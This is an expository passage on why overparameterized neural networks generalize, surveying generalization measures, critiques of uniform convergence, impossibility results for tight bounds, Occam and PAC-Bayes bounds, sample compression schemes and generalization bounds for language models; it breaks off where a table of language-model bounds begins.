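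A popular answer is that gradient descent prefers simple predictors among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that "simple" has changed meaning. In the classical theory it describes a class of predictors, and a theorem connects the simplicity of the class to a small gap between training and test error. The newer accounts apply it to a single network with, say, a low weight norm, and according to Sterkenburg and colleagues no theorem connects that property to generalization. This is a little too strong, since the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues is a theorem about weight norms, but that bound is vacuous on real networks and so doesn't explain why they generalize. A small calculation by Zhang and colleagues is also evidence that the norm doesn't fully explain generalization. They fitted handwritten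 digits exactly with the smallest-norm solution of a linear model and got a test error of 1.2 percent with a norm of about 220. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm to 390.

### Which measures track the gap?

A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly by their true generalization gap. If the gap were always a thousandth of the bound, for example, the ranking would be right and one could hope to fix the constant later. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more than 40 measures rank networks correctly, some taken from bounds and others from earlier experiments.

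"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" varied seven training choices: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Combining three values of each gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN, of house-number images brought the total to over 10,000. Every network was trained to the same low loss, because differences in training loss would otherwise predict the generalization gap.

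Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by checking, for pairs of networks, whether the network with the larger measure also had the larger generalization gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. They also computed a stricter score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single training choice and then averages over the seven choices. A measure that tracked depth and was otherwise random would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

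| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
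| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The correlations for the first four measures have the wrong sign. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this collection, whereas the VC dimension and the parameter count increase with depth. The spectral-norm bound, which resembles that of Bartlett and colleagues, did worst, with a negative correlation for all seven choices and −0.908 for depth. More dropout also usually shrank the gap while the norms grew. These results don't refute the theorems, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls, but a measure that rises as the gap shrinks can't explain why one network generalizes better than another.

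The path norm, which sums products of squared weights along every path from input to output, did much better. The best measure in the table was sharpness, which here depends on the smallest change to the weights, relative to their size, that raises the training error to 10 percent. Its Ψ was higher than 0.487, the Ψ of an artificial measure made by adding a little random noise to the true gap. Sharpness is closely related to bounds that start from a prior over networks.

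However, a measure that does well on average can still fail completely in some cases. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a linear classifier that separates two classes perfectly. One can bound its risk using the length of its weight vector, but multiplying all the weights by ten changes the length without changing any prediction. The length depends on both the data and the training procedure, so it may track the risk under one procedure but not under another.

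Dziugaite and colleagues scored measures of generalization by their worst case. They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each comparison involved two configurations that differed in one respect, such as depth 2 against depth 3, with ten training runs of each, giving 100 pairs. A measure's error was the share of pairs, weighted by the size of the difference in generalization gap, for which it predicted the larger gap for the wrong network. Every measure was wrong on all pairs in at least one comparison, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time.

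This standard is harsh, since one bad comparison is enough to fail a measure that does well elsewhere. The results for individual training choices are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did better than the others on learning rate. Most failed on depth, although a few that start from a prior held up in some of those comparisons. Width hardly affected the generalization gap. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths showed a difference larger than the noise, so a bound that grows quickly with width reflects an effect that is mostly absent in these networks.

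### Bounds that grow with more data

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, reports a more basic failure. A bound that explains the test error should fall as more training data lowers that error, but two norm-based bounds grew instead. The experiments trained five-layer ReLU networks, with 1,024 units per layer, on handwritten digits. Training used one image at a time and stopped once 99 percent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples m grew, the test error fell like 1/m^0.43. But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m. The two bounds, one of them from Bartlett and colleagues, grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times the data reduces the error by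 a factor of 2.7 and raises the bounds by a factor of almost 5. Older parameter-counting bounds do shrink with more data, like 1/√m.

The growth was weaker with larger batches, so one might blame these particular norms and look for better ones. Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence itself. Their argument considers the smallest class to which anyone could apply it. Set aside an unlucky fraction δ of the possible training samples, call the rest typical, and collect only the predictors that the learner outputs on typical samples. A two-sided uniform bound must then cover the difference between population risk and training error, in either direction, for every collected predictor on every typical sample. They constructed a simple problem in which even this bound is vacuous:

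1. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has a signal part, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and a noise part made up of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D. The noise vector's squared length is therefore about 32. D is much larger than m.
2. The learner is a linear classifier that starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2mu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. It predicts the sign of the total score.
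3. On a fresh example, the signal contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the score. The fresh noise is almost at right angles to the training noise and contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D). With D = 1,024m that is 1, and the classifier is wrong about 3 times in 100,000.
4. On a training example, the example's own noise vector is part of the weights and contributes another 32y or so. The score is about 36y, and the training error is zero.
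5. Now reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training sample S and keep the labels. On this new sample S′, the noise contributes about −32y and the total is about −28y. The classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong.
6. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a training sample as S. If δ is at most 1/4, there is at least an even chance that both samples are typical. The bound must therefore cover a predictor with a population risk near 0 and an error of 1 on a typical sample, so it is close to 1.

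If this learner had been trained on S′, it would have produced a different classifier that fits S′. The problem is that the bound pairs every predictor with every sample, including samples from which the learner would never produce that predictor.

The construction is artificial, but Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The network's test error fell roughly as 1/√m. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point, even though the new sample was as likely as the original. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points. Fresh inputs rarely land in the distorted regions, so the distortions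 add little to the risk, but they make the uniform bound useless. Their results don't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

### Replies in defence of uniform convergence

In the linear construction, every collected predictor has a tiny population risk. The difference is large only because the predictor's error on S′ is much higher than its risk, which is harmless. The argument therefore does not apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the risk can exceed the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but note that existing techniques bound both directions and are not easy to make one-sided. It would also be circular to select predictors already known to have low risk and then use that selection to show that their risk is low.

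Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep two-sided bounds but apply them to a different predictor. For a learned predictor h and any surrogate Q, the expected gap of h is the sum of three expectations:

(risk of h − risk of Q) + (risk of Q − training error of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h)

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle term, so Q should come from a small class while staying close to h. In the linear construction, Q could be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This classifier has few remaining parameters and makes no training mistakes, and by the calculation in step 3 its risk is almost equal to h's.

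Negrea and colleagues study linear regression with noisy labels and more features than examples. The learner picks the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly, noise included. No class that contains this predictor with probability above 2/3 has a uniform bound that shrinks to zero. They therefore analyze a surrogate, the smallest weight vector that fits the same data with the noise removed from the labels. The surrogate has a higher training error than the original predictor because it doesn't fit the noise, but under a known condition on how the features vary together, it belongs to a class where uniform convergence holds. They use this result to bound the expected risk of the original predictor.

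Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered deleting the noise weights, and they argued that a bound on the modified classifier doesn't fully explain why the original one generalizes. In the decomposition, the missing part of the explanation is the difference between the two classifiers' risks, which needs a separate argument. Negrea and colleagues accept this division. Developers also can't compute a surrogate that requires noise-free labels. The method is useful for understanding a learner but doesn't certify a particular network.

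Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro replied differently in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020). They also studied noisy linear regression and confirmed that no two-sided uniform bound can show that the risk of the smallest-norm exact fit approaches the best possible. But a learner that picks this fit always has zero training error, so it is enough to bound the risk of those predictors in a norm ball that fit the sample exactly. This weaker form of uniform convergence explains the learner's success in their setting. It also avoids the problem in the linear construction, because the classifier trained on S doesn't fit S′, so the bound doesn't have to cover that pair.

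### No bound is tight everywhere

These replies make a proof technique work for particular problems. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied what any bound could achieve, however it is proved. They call a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Their first result covers bounds computed only from the training set and the learned predictor. If the class has a large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such estimate of the risk is off by about 1/8 or more in a substantial share of cases.

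The coin-toss example behind the fundamental theorem, here with d shattered points, shows why. Suppose one learner ignores the data and always outputs a fixed labelling, which happens to be the true one, so its risk is 0. Another picks at random among all the labellings that fit the sample, so it guesses on unseen points and its risk is again about 1/4 or more. In both cases, a bound can use only a training sample and a random labelling that fits it. Since the two cases look the same, the bound must give the same value for both, and no single number is within 1/8 of both risks.

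A held-out set can be used to distinguish the two learners, but it provides data that the bound doesn't use. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the result covers VC, Rademacher, spectral-norm and path-norm bounds as usually stated, and sharpness measures too, though they acknowledge that others may classify these differently. They also suggest that it partly explains why many of the published bounds Jiang and colleagues examined are not tight. The theorem doesn't show that a given bound is loose for a given network on real photographs, because the difficult cases include arbitrary labellings of the images, which nobody expects to meet.

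A bound might do better if it also took the learning algorithm into account, since stochastic gradient descent doesn't choose at random among all the networks that fit the data. For bounds of this kind, Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off between learning well and knowing that one has learned well. Suppose inputs are lists of d numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is the remainder when a weighted sum of them is divided by 11. Any two different rules of this kind agree on 1/11 of all inputs. With n examples, fewer than d, no learner can identify every rule, so consider one that prefers a particular family of rules with n free weights. About 90 percent of the time, exactly one rule in the family fits the data. The learner then outputs that rule and has zero training error whether or not the true rule is in the family, but its risk is 0 if it is and 10/11 if it isn't.

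Gastpar and colleagues proved that for such a learner no estimate, even one based on a complete description of the algorithm, can be guaranteed to come within 0.45 of the true risk with probability above 0.6. Guessing 0 or 10/11 at random already comes that close with probability 0.5. A learner that always outputs the same rule avoids this problem, because its training error is a good estimate of its risk, but it learns nothing. The preference that lets the learner succeed on some rules also makes its successes hard to distinguish from its failures.

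Sums of remainders are very different from photographs or text, but Gastpar and colleagues reply that neural networks can represent the two-label version of these rules, and that gradient descent provably learns them in some specific architectures. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2024), by the same four authors, shows that certain preferences make a learner unstable, meaning that small changes in the data can greatly change its output, and that such learners have no tight bounds. It also shows that tight bounds do exist for sufficiently stable learners. Whether a bound can be tight therefore depends partly on the training algorithm's stability, which one can study separately.

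The theorems don't rule out bounds that assume something about the distribution. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized networks state the distributions on which it should be tight, or the restrictions on the algorithm that make it tight. The condition on the features in the regression example is an assumption about the distribution. For images and language, there is no agreed description of what makes the data favourable, and according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, it is still unclear whether explanations based on small classes apply to practical networks. The training sample can't supply the assumption by itself. Among all the functions that fit the sample, equally many assign each possible label to any given unseen input, so some preference among functions has to come from elsewhere. The impossibility results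 allow a bound that uses such a preference to be valid for every distribution but tight only where the data suit the preference.

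## Bounds from priors, short descriptions and small subsamples

The union bound used so far divides the failure probability δ equally among the predictors in a class. A network that training is likely to find gets the same share as one that memorizes labels. With unequal shares, the bound can be tighter for some predictors than for others and still hold for every distribution.

### Unequal shares of the failure probability

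Before seeing any data, choose a prior P, which gives each predictor h a weight P(h) such that the weights add up to at most 1. Allow h to be misleading with probability P(h)δ. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality says that a single predictor's risk exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for ε gives each predictor its own margin, and the failure probabilities still add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

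population risk ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The class can even be countably infinite. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the earlier formula, except for a factor of 2 in the logarithm that came from bounding deviations in both directions.

The prior doesn't have to be true or match anyone's beliefs. If it puts tiny weights on the predictors that training selects, the bound is loose but still correct. However, the prior has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise a developer could train a network, give that network a weight of 1 and get a bound with almost no penalty.

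One way to choose a prior is to encode each predictor as a string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, the values 2^−L, where L is the length of a predictor's string, sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). So P(h) = 2^−L is a valid prior, and ln(1/P(h)) is L ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. Learning theorists call the resulting bound an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

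The earlier network, with one million 32-bit parameters and one million training examples, takes 32 million bits to write out in full, and the penalty is the same useless 330 percentage points as before. If the developer compresses the network to 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, the penalty falls to 19 points with δ = 0.01. If the compressed network also makes no training mistakes, the sharper argument for the realizable case replaces the square root with (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m, which limits the risk to 6.9 percent.

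This bound can distinguish learning from memorizing, unlike a bound that depends only on the class. Suppose the m labels are coin tosses. At most 2^(m−10) predictors have codes of m − 10 bits or fewer, and each matches all the labels with probability 2^−m. So with probability above 99.9 percent, any predictor that fits all the labels needs more than m − 10 bits, which makes its penalty about 0.59 or more, above its true risk of one half. The same architecture trained on true labels may yield a network with a much shorter description and a much lower bound. With two equally common labels, though, the square-root formula gives a bound below one half, the error rate of random guessing, only if the description uses less than about 0.7 bits per training example.

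### Randomized predictors

If the weights of a network can be any real numbers, a smooth prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero, and the penalty is infinite. Rounding the weights is one remedy. Another is to bound the risk of a randomized predictor, which is what PAC-Bayes theorems do. David McAllester proved the first of them in the late 1990s. Training then produces a probability distribution Q over networks, and for each new input the predictor draws a network from Q and returns its answer. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the theorem in a form that McAllester published in 2003 and Andreas Maurer tightened. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

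average risk under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over predictors h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals the prior P, and it grows as Q concentrates on predictors that have little weight under P. If Q puts all its weight on one predictor h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the Occam penalty. If Q is the prior restricted to a region that has a share s of the prior's weight, the divergence is ln(1/s). A region of good networks with a large share of the prior's weight therefore has a small penalty, even if each network in it would take many bits to write down.

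For neural networks, P and Q are usually Gaussian. Suppose the prior P adds noise with standard deviation σ to each weight's starting value, and Q adds the same amount of noise to its trained value. If training moved the weights by a total distance D, the divergence is D²/(2σ²). Doubling σ divides the divergence by four, but the networks drawn from Q may then make more mistakes. The bound is low only if the network still works well under noise that is large compared with D. Sharpness, the most successful measure in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, quantifies this tolerance.

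### Bounds computed for image networks

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy applied PAC-Bayes to the digit networks whose VC dimensions were in the tens of millions. They started from weights found by gradient descent and adjusted the centre and spread of Q to minimize the bound. The resulting bounds on the error rate were between 16 and 22 percent. The randomized networks misclassified about 3.5 percent of test images, and the original networks less than 2 percent. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was above 1, as one would hope.

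Non-vacuous bounds are harder to obtain on ImageNet. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, deleted many of the weights of a small image network and rounded the rest so that the network had a short description. This guaranteed an error rate of at most 96.5 percent. The bound is loose, since the network's actual error rate is below 50 percent, but it is non-vacuous because guessing among 1,000 labels gives an error rate of 99.9 percent. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues let the weights move from their starting point only along a limited number of random directions, so a description needs to record only how far the weights moved in each direction. This lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5 percent and gave a bound of 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing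 gives an error rate of 90 percent.

None of the three bounds covers the network a developer would want to use. Dziugaite and Roy's bound applies to a randomized version of the network, and the other two apply to compressed versions.

Bounds can be much tighter if the prior comes from part of the data. Bazinet and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on half of the CIFAR-10 images available for this step, then trained a small, compressible correction to it on the other half. The prior is valid because it was chosen without using the second half. The corrected network had a test error of 14.95 percent and a bound of 20.15 percent. A PAC-Bayes version had a test error of 11.33 percent and a bound of 14.04 percent.

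But the correction took up only about 30 bytes, and the divergence in the PAC-Bayes version averaged 1.6, so Q barely differed from the prior. As Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge, the compressed network improved only marginally after the first stage, if at all. Nearly all the learning happened in that first stage, so the bound is close to an ordinary test of the first-stage network on images it hadn't seen. It therefore does little to explain why the first stage worked.

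### Predictors defined by a few examples

A description can also refer to the training data. Suppose each example is a point in the plane, and the class contains all rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, each of which labels the points inside it positive. If some rectangle labels the whole sample correctly, a learner can output the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples, at most four in total, are enough to redraw this rectangle and recover the label of every other example in the sample.

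A rule that throws away most of the data and still recovers all the labels is unlikely to have overfitted. Suppose a learner has 1,000 examples and the positions of the ones it will keep are fixed in advance, say the 3rd, 70th, 512th and 800th. The rectangle they define doesn't depend on the other 996 examples, so those serve as a fresh test of it. If its risk is above ε, it labels all 996 correctly with probability at most exp(−996ε). The learner actually chooses which examples to keep after seeing them all, but there are only about 41.6 billion ways to choose at most four out of 1,000, so about 35 bits are enough to specify the rectangle, even though the class of rectangles is infinite. A union bound over these choices, with δ = 0.01, limits the risk to 2.9 percent.

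A sample compression scheme for a class of predictors consists of two fixed rules. The first selects at most k examples from any sample that some member of the class fits perfectly, and may add a note of b bits. The second turns these into a predictor that labels the whole sample correctly. Neither k nor b may depend on the sample size. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced such schemes in 1986 and proved that every class with one is PAC learnable from a number of examples that grows like (k + b)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

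They also asked whether, conversely, every learnable class with two labels has such a scheme. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension d is always enough. Moran and Yehudayoff first proved in 2016 that every such class has a scheme whose size does not depend on the sample, but the size of their scheme was exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits.

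Their predictor is a weighted vote of members of the class. The difficulty is specifying which members vote, and with what weights, using few examples.

1. Both rules agree beforehand on an order of all the predictors in the class. The first rule picks a set W of points from the sample. Predictors that label W in the same way form a cell, and the earliest predictor in each cell gets a vote. The second rule can work out this list from W without any labels. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the list has at most (|W| + 1)^d members.
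2. Suppose that some weighting of the voters gives at most a quarter of the weight to the wrong answer at every sample point. The first rule then repeatedly finds the point where the current vote is worst and shifts weight away from the voters that are wrong there. After a number of rounds of order d log d, the average of the weights so far gives a correct majority at every point. The scheme keeps the labelled points used in these rounds, and the second rule repeats the calculation.
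3. To find a suitable W, start with no points and all the weight on a predictor that fits the sample. Each round shifts weight towards earlier predictors in the same cell, at the cost of slightly more error, and adds points to W that split the cells.
4. Every round except the last raises the entropy of the cells' weights (a measure of how evenly the weight is spread) by at least 1/128 of a bit. The entropy can't exceed d log₂(|W| + 1), which grows only logarithmically as W grows. The process therefore stops after a number of rounds of order d log d.

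Moran and Yehudayoff had instead kept enough examples to specify each voter separately, and the number of voters depended on a quantity that can be exponential in d.

Cogentic, an AI system of cooperating agents running on the model Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof. It received the conjecture and three grades of result to aim for, but no hints about the method. It first found a scheme of size about d^16, then improved it to about d^6, d^3 and finally the published bound, at a total cost of about $344. Cai and colleagues then simplified the proof and related it to earlier work. The conjecture that a size proportional to d is enough remains open.

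The theorem doesn't improve the guarantees for any particular learner. A scheme of size d² gives a sample complexity of roughly d²/ε, whereas the optimal learners described earlier need only d/ε. For half-planes, where d = 3, the constants in the proof also allow W to contain more than 43 billion points, although much smaller schemes have long existed. The theorem matters conceptually because it shows that the data in any learnable two-label problem can be explained using a moderate number of the data points. This isn't true with infinitely many labels, since Pabbaraju has constructed a class that is learnable, because its DS dimension is 1, but for which every compression scheme must grow with the sample.

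### A guarantee for the unaltered network

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to use these methods on a network without changing it. Let f be the target network and h a simpler surrogate, for which one of the bounds above is tight. On any input where f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two give different labels. So

risk of f ≤ risk of h + probability that f and h disagree.

The disagreement doesn't depend on the true label, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs that neither network has seen. If the networks disagree on k of these inputs, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is the highest rate at which k or fewer disagreements would have probability at least δ. The target can have any architecture, and the calculation doesn't depend on its complexity.

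The experiments used a small convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST), with a test error of 0.50 percent, and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84 percent. These are the upper limits on the targets' error rates, in percent:

| How the limit was obtained | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83 | 28.13 |
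| Surrogate with a short description | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Surrogate trained on a subset built up by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| Surrogate trained on a subset chosen by the best other selection method | 21.50 | 81.72 |
| Earlier bound that partitions the input space | 86.55 | 90.58 |
| Earlier bound based on weight norms | 3 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^21 |

The random subset did best because it was chosen without looking at the data. The examples left out therefore serve as a held-out set for the surrogate, and no union bound is needed. If the data guide the choice, the bound must cover every subset that could have been chosen. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 36,000 labelled images were available for training surrogates, and accounting for which tenth of them the learner kept would add about 42 percentage points to the error bound under the square-root formula.

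If the surrogate h is wrong more often than f, their disagreement rate is at least the difference between their error rates, so the upper bound on f's risk cannot be lower than twice the risk of h minus the risk of f. For the short-description surrogate on CIFAR-10, this minimum is about 24 percent, and collecting more unlabelled images cannot lower it.

When labels are available, testing the network directly is much simpler. The roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement on CIFAR-10 came from the labelled training set. If the ResNet18 is wrong on 5.84 percent of them, a direct test on those images would give an upper limit of about 6.5 percent on its error rate. The surrogate method is worth using only when fresh inputs are easy to get but hard to label.

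Bazinet and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, then trained the surrogate to imitate it on the unlabelled reviews. Since the surrogate now depended on those reviews, its description length entered both the bound on its risk and the bound on the disagreement. They used the Huber loss, a smooth loss that here runs from 0 to 0.18. GPT-2's test loss was 0.010 and its bound was 0.152, which is non-vacuous but more than four-fifths of the maximum. The smaller DistilBERT had a lower bound of 0.059, with a test loss of 0.012. The bounds on the error rate were below 50 percent for both models.

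A more practical use may be to compare two versions of one model. Developers often round a network's weights to make it cheaper to run. For 4-bit versions of both language models, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the change in error rate at about 2 percentage points, even though they had no useful bound on the error rate of either the original or the rounded network. A developer who had tested the original could therefore apply most of what the test showed to the rounded version.

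### Why should short descriptions fit the world?

An Occam bound holds for any code, but to get a good bound, a developer must choose, before seeing the data, a code that gives some accurate predictor a short description. Why should we expect a natural code to do this?

The data alone can't supply one. As the counting argument at the end of the previous section showed, equally many of the functions that fit a sample give each possible label to an unseen input. With n possible inputs, k labels and m inputs seen, each label gets k^(n−m−1) of the k^(n−m) functions that fit. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example with inputs and labels from 0 to 18. If f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, about 288 quintillion functions fit, and they are evenly divided among the 19 possible values of f(0).

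Most people would guess f(x) = x, which fits the three observations and gives 0. The cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken as a remainder after division by 19, also fits them but gives 9. A learning theorist might prefer the line because there are only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 cubic polynomials. But the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² also number 361. A uniform convergence bound for a finite class depends on the class only through its size, so it would be the same for these cubics as for the lines if someone had fixed both classes in advance, even though the class of cubics looks tailored to the data.

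Experience with other problems cannot settle the matter either. One can treat a series of problems as a single function from each problem's number to its solution. By the same counting argument, after any number of solved problems, every possible solution to the next one is equally common among the series that match the solutions so far.

None of this contradicts the Occam bound. Take 1,000 different inputs with two possible labels, and all the predictors with codes of at most 100 bits. If the true function were random, the chance that any of these predictors fitted every label would be at most 2^−900. The bound would still be correct, because short predictors would nearly always have a high training error. Someone who knew the function was random would attribute a good fit to the small probability of failure, δ, that the bound allows. The theorem therefore doesn't assume that the world is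 simple. But whether a short predictor can achieve low training error depends on the problem, and no theorem about generalization can guarantee that one will.

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neural networks succeed by combining a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones. A soft preference excludes nothing, so the network can still fit complicated data, but it favors the simpler of two functions that fit equally well. Wilson measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. This would explain how the same network can memorize random labels and still generalize from true ones, but not why the functions that matter should have short programs.

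*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* tries to answer that question without assuming that they do. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that predicts a sequence by averaging over all programs, with a weight that halves for every additional bit of program length. This average gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a program of weight w gives it, so its total logarithmic loss on any sequence is at most ln(1/w) higher than that program's. However, program length depends on the programming language. A suitable language can make any chosen program short, and one can read any prior as a preference for short descriptions in some code.

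The proposed solution is to let programs look up everything the learner already has access to, including existing software and data. Predictors are then measured by how accessible they are from the learner's position, instead of how simple they are in themselves. In the example above, a short program can produce f(x) = x after a single observation, but a program that produced the cubic that early would need the later observations built in. The main theorem is that, up to a constant, another predictor can outperform this version of Solomonoff induction by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the learner lacked. A companion result shows that no short program can reliably create such information.

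This guarantees only that the method will do about as well as any realistic competitor, which may still be badly. The method also can't be computed, because no program can determine in general which other programs will ever produce output. The evidence that trained networks approximate it is preliminary. One of the more concrete findings is that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of all weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search among networks that fit the data would then tend to find such functions, but a narrow network isn't the same as a short program, and developers don't train by random search.

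Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that rest on the simplicity of a single network, and add that which functions count as simple depends on the choice of description language. They also consider compression bounds like those of Zhou and Lotfi, which apply to individual predictors. These bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the link to good generalization depends on an assumption about the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues base this assumption on the large amount of structure in real datasets, but that structure is what needs explaining.

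One possible justification for the assumption is that the world is simple. But this is a strong metaphysical claim, and citing the success of machine learning as evidence for it would be circular, because the claim is meant to explain that success. Another possibility that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss is that people make datasets simple when they decide what to photograph, how to sort it and which cases to leave out. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, with its ten distinct classes, but less so for internet text, which developers collect with much less selection.

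The criticism seems right about explanation. If the codewords were shuffled among the predictors before seeing the data, the Occam bound would be just as valid but almost certainly useless, so the proof does not depend on predictors with short codewords being simple. This matters less for certification, because a developer who has a 12.5-kilobyte network with few training mistakes can use the bound without knowing why such a network exists, provided that the code was fixed in advance and the examples are i.i.d. But the theorem does not show, before training, whether such a network can be found or how many examples that would take.

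## Bounds computed for language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its usual loss is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a log loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound of 15.62 bits or more is vacuous for that model.

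The Occam bound doesn't apply directly to language models. It assumes independent examples, but each token depends on the ones before it. It also assumes a loss with a fixed range, but the log loss has no upper limit because a model can give the next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Finally, a model that answers questions usually samples its answers at random, so its score on the same prompt can vary.

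### Whole documents as examples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one example because documents picked at random from a collection are independent, while the tokens within a document are not. The loss on a document is the average log loss over its tokens.

To give the loss a range, they mixed the model's predictions with uniform guessing over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

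mixed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, all losses lie within a range Δ of about 18.8 bits, and the mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. The Occam bound then holds with its square-root term multiplied by Δ.

The model still needs a very short description, because its training set contains far fewer documents than it has parameters. Lotfi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, under two restrictions. Training could change a weight matrix only by adding a product of two thin matrices (a low-rank adapter). The entries of those thin matrices could change only along a limited number of random directions (a random subspace), as in the 93.5 percent bound for ImageNet.

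The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 70.76 for the same architecture trained without restrictions. But the restrictions raised the loss on held-out text from 4.35 bits to 10.53. The restricted model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with about 1 in 20 for the unrestricted model. The 12.12-bit bound applies only to the restricted, smoothed model, which often produced ungrammatical text.

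### Redrawing the next token

A year later the same group found a way to count tokens instead of documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, compare the loss on each actual token with the expected loss if the next token were redrawn after the same preceding text. The difference has an average of zero whatever came before. A running total of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can stray, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent draws. If every loss lies in a range of size Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model h satisfies

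average expected loss in the m contexts ≤ training loss + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of tokens. Since m is now in the billions or trillions, developers no longer have to restrict training. They can take a finished model and round its weights. These are some of the bounds, in bits per token:

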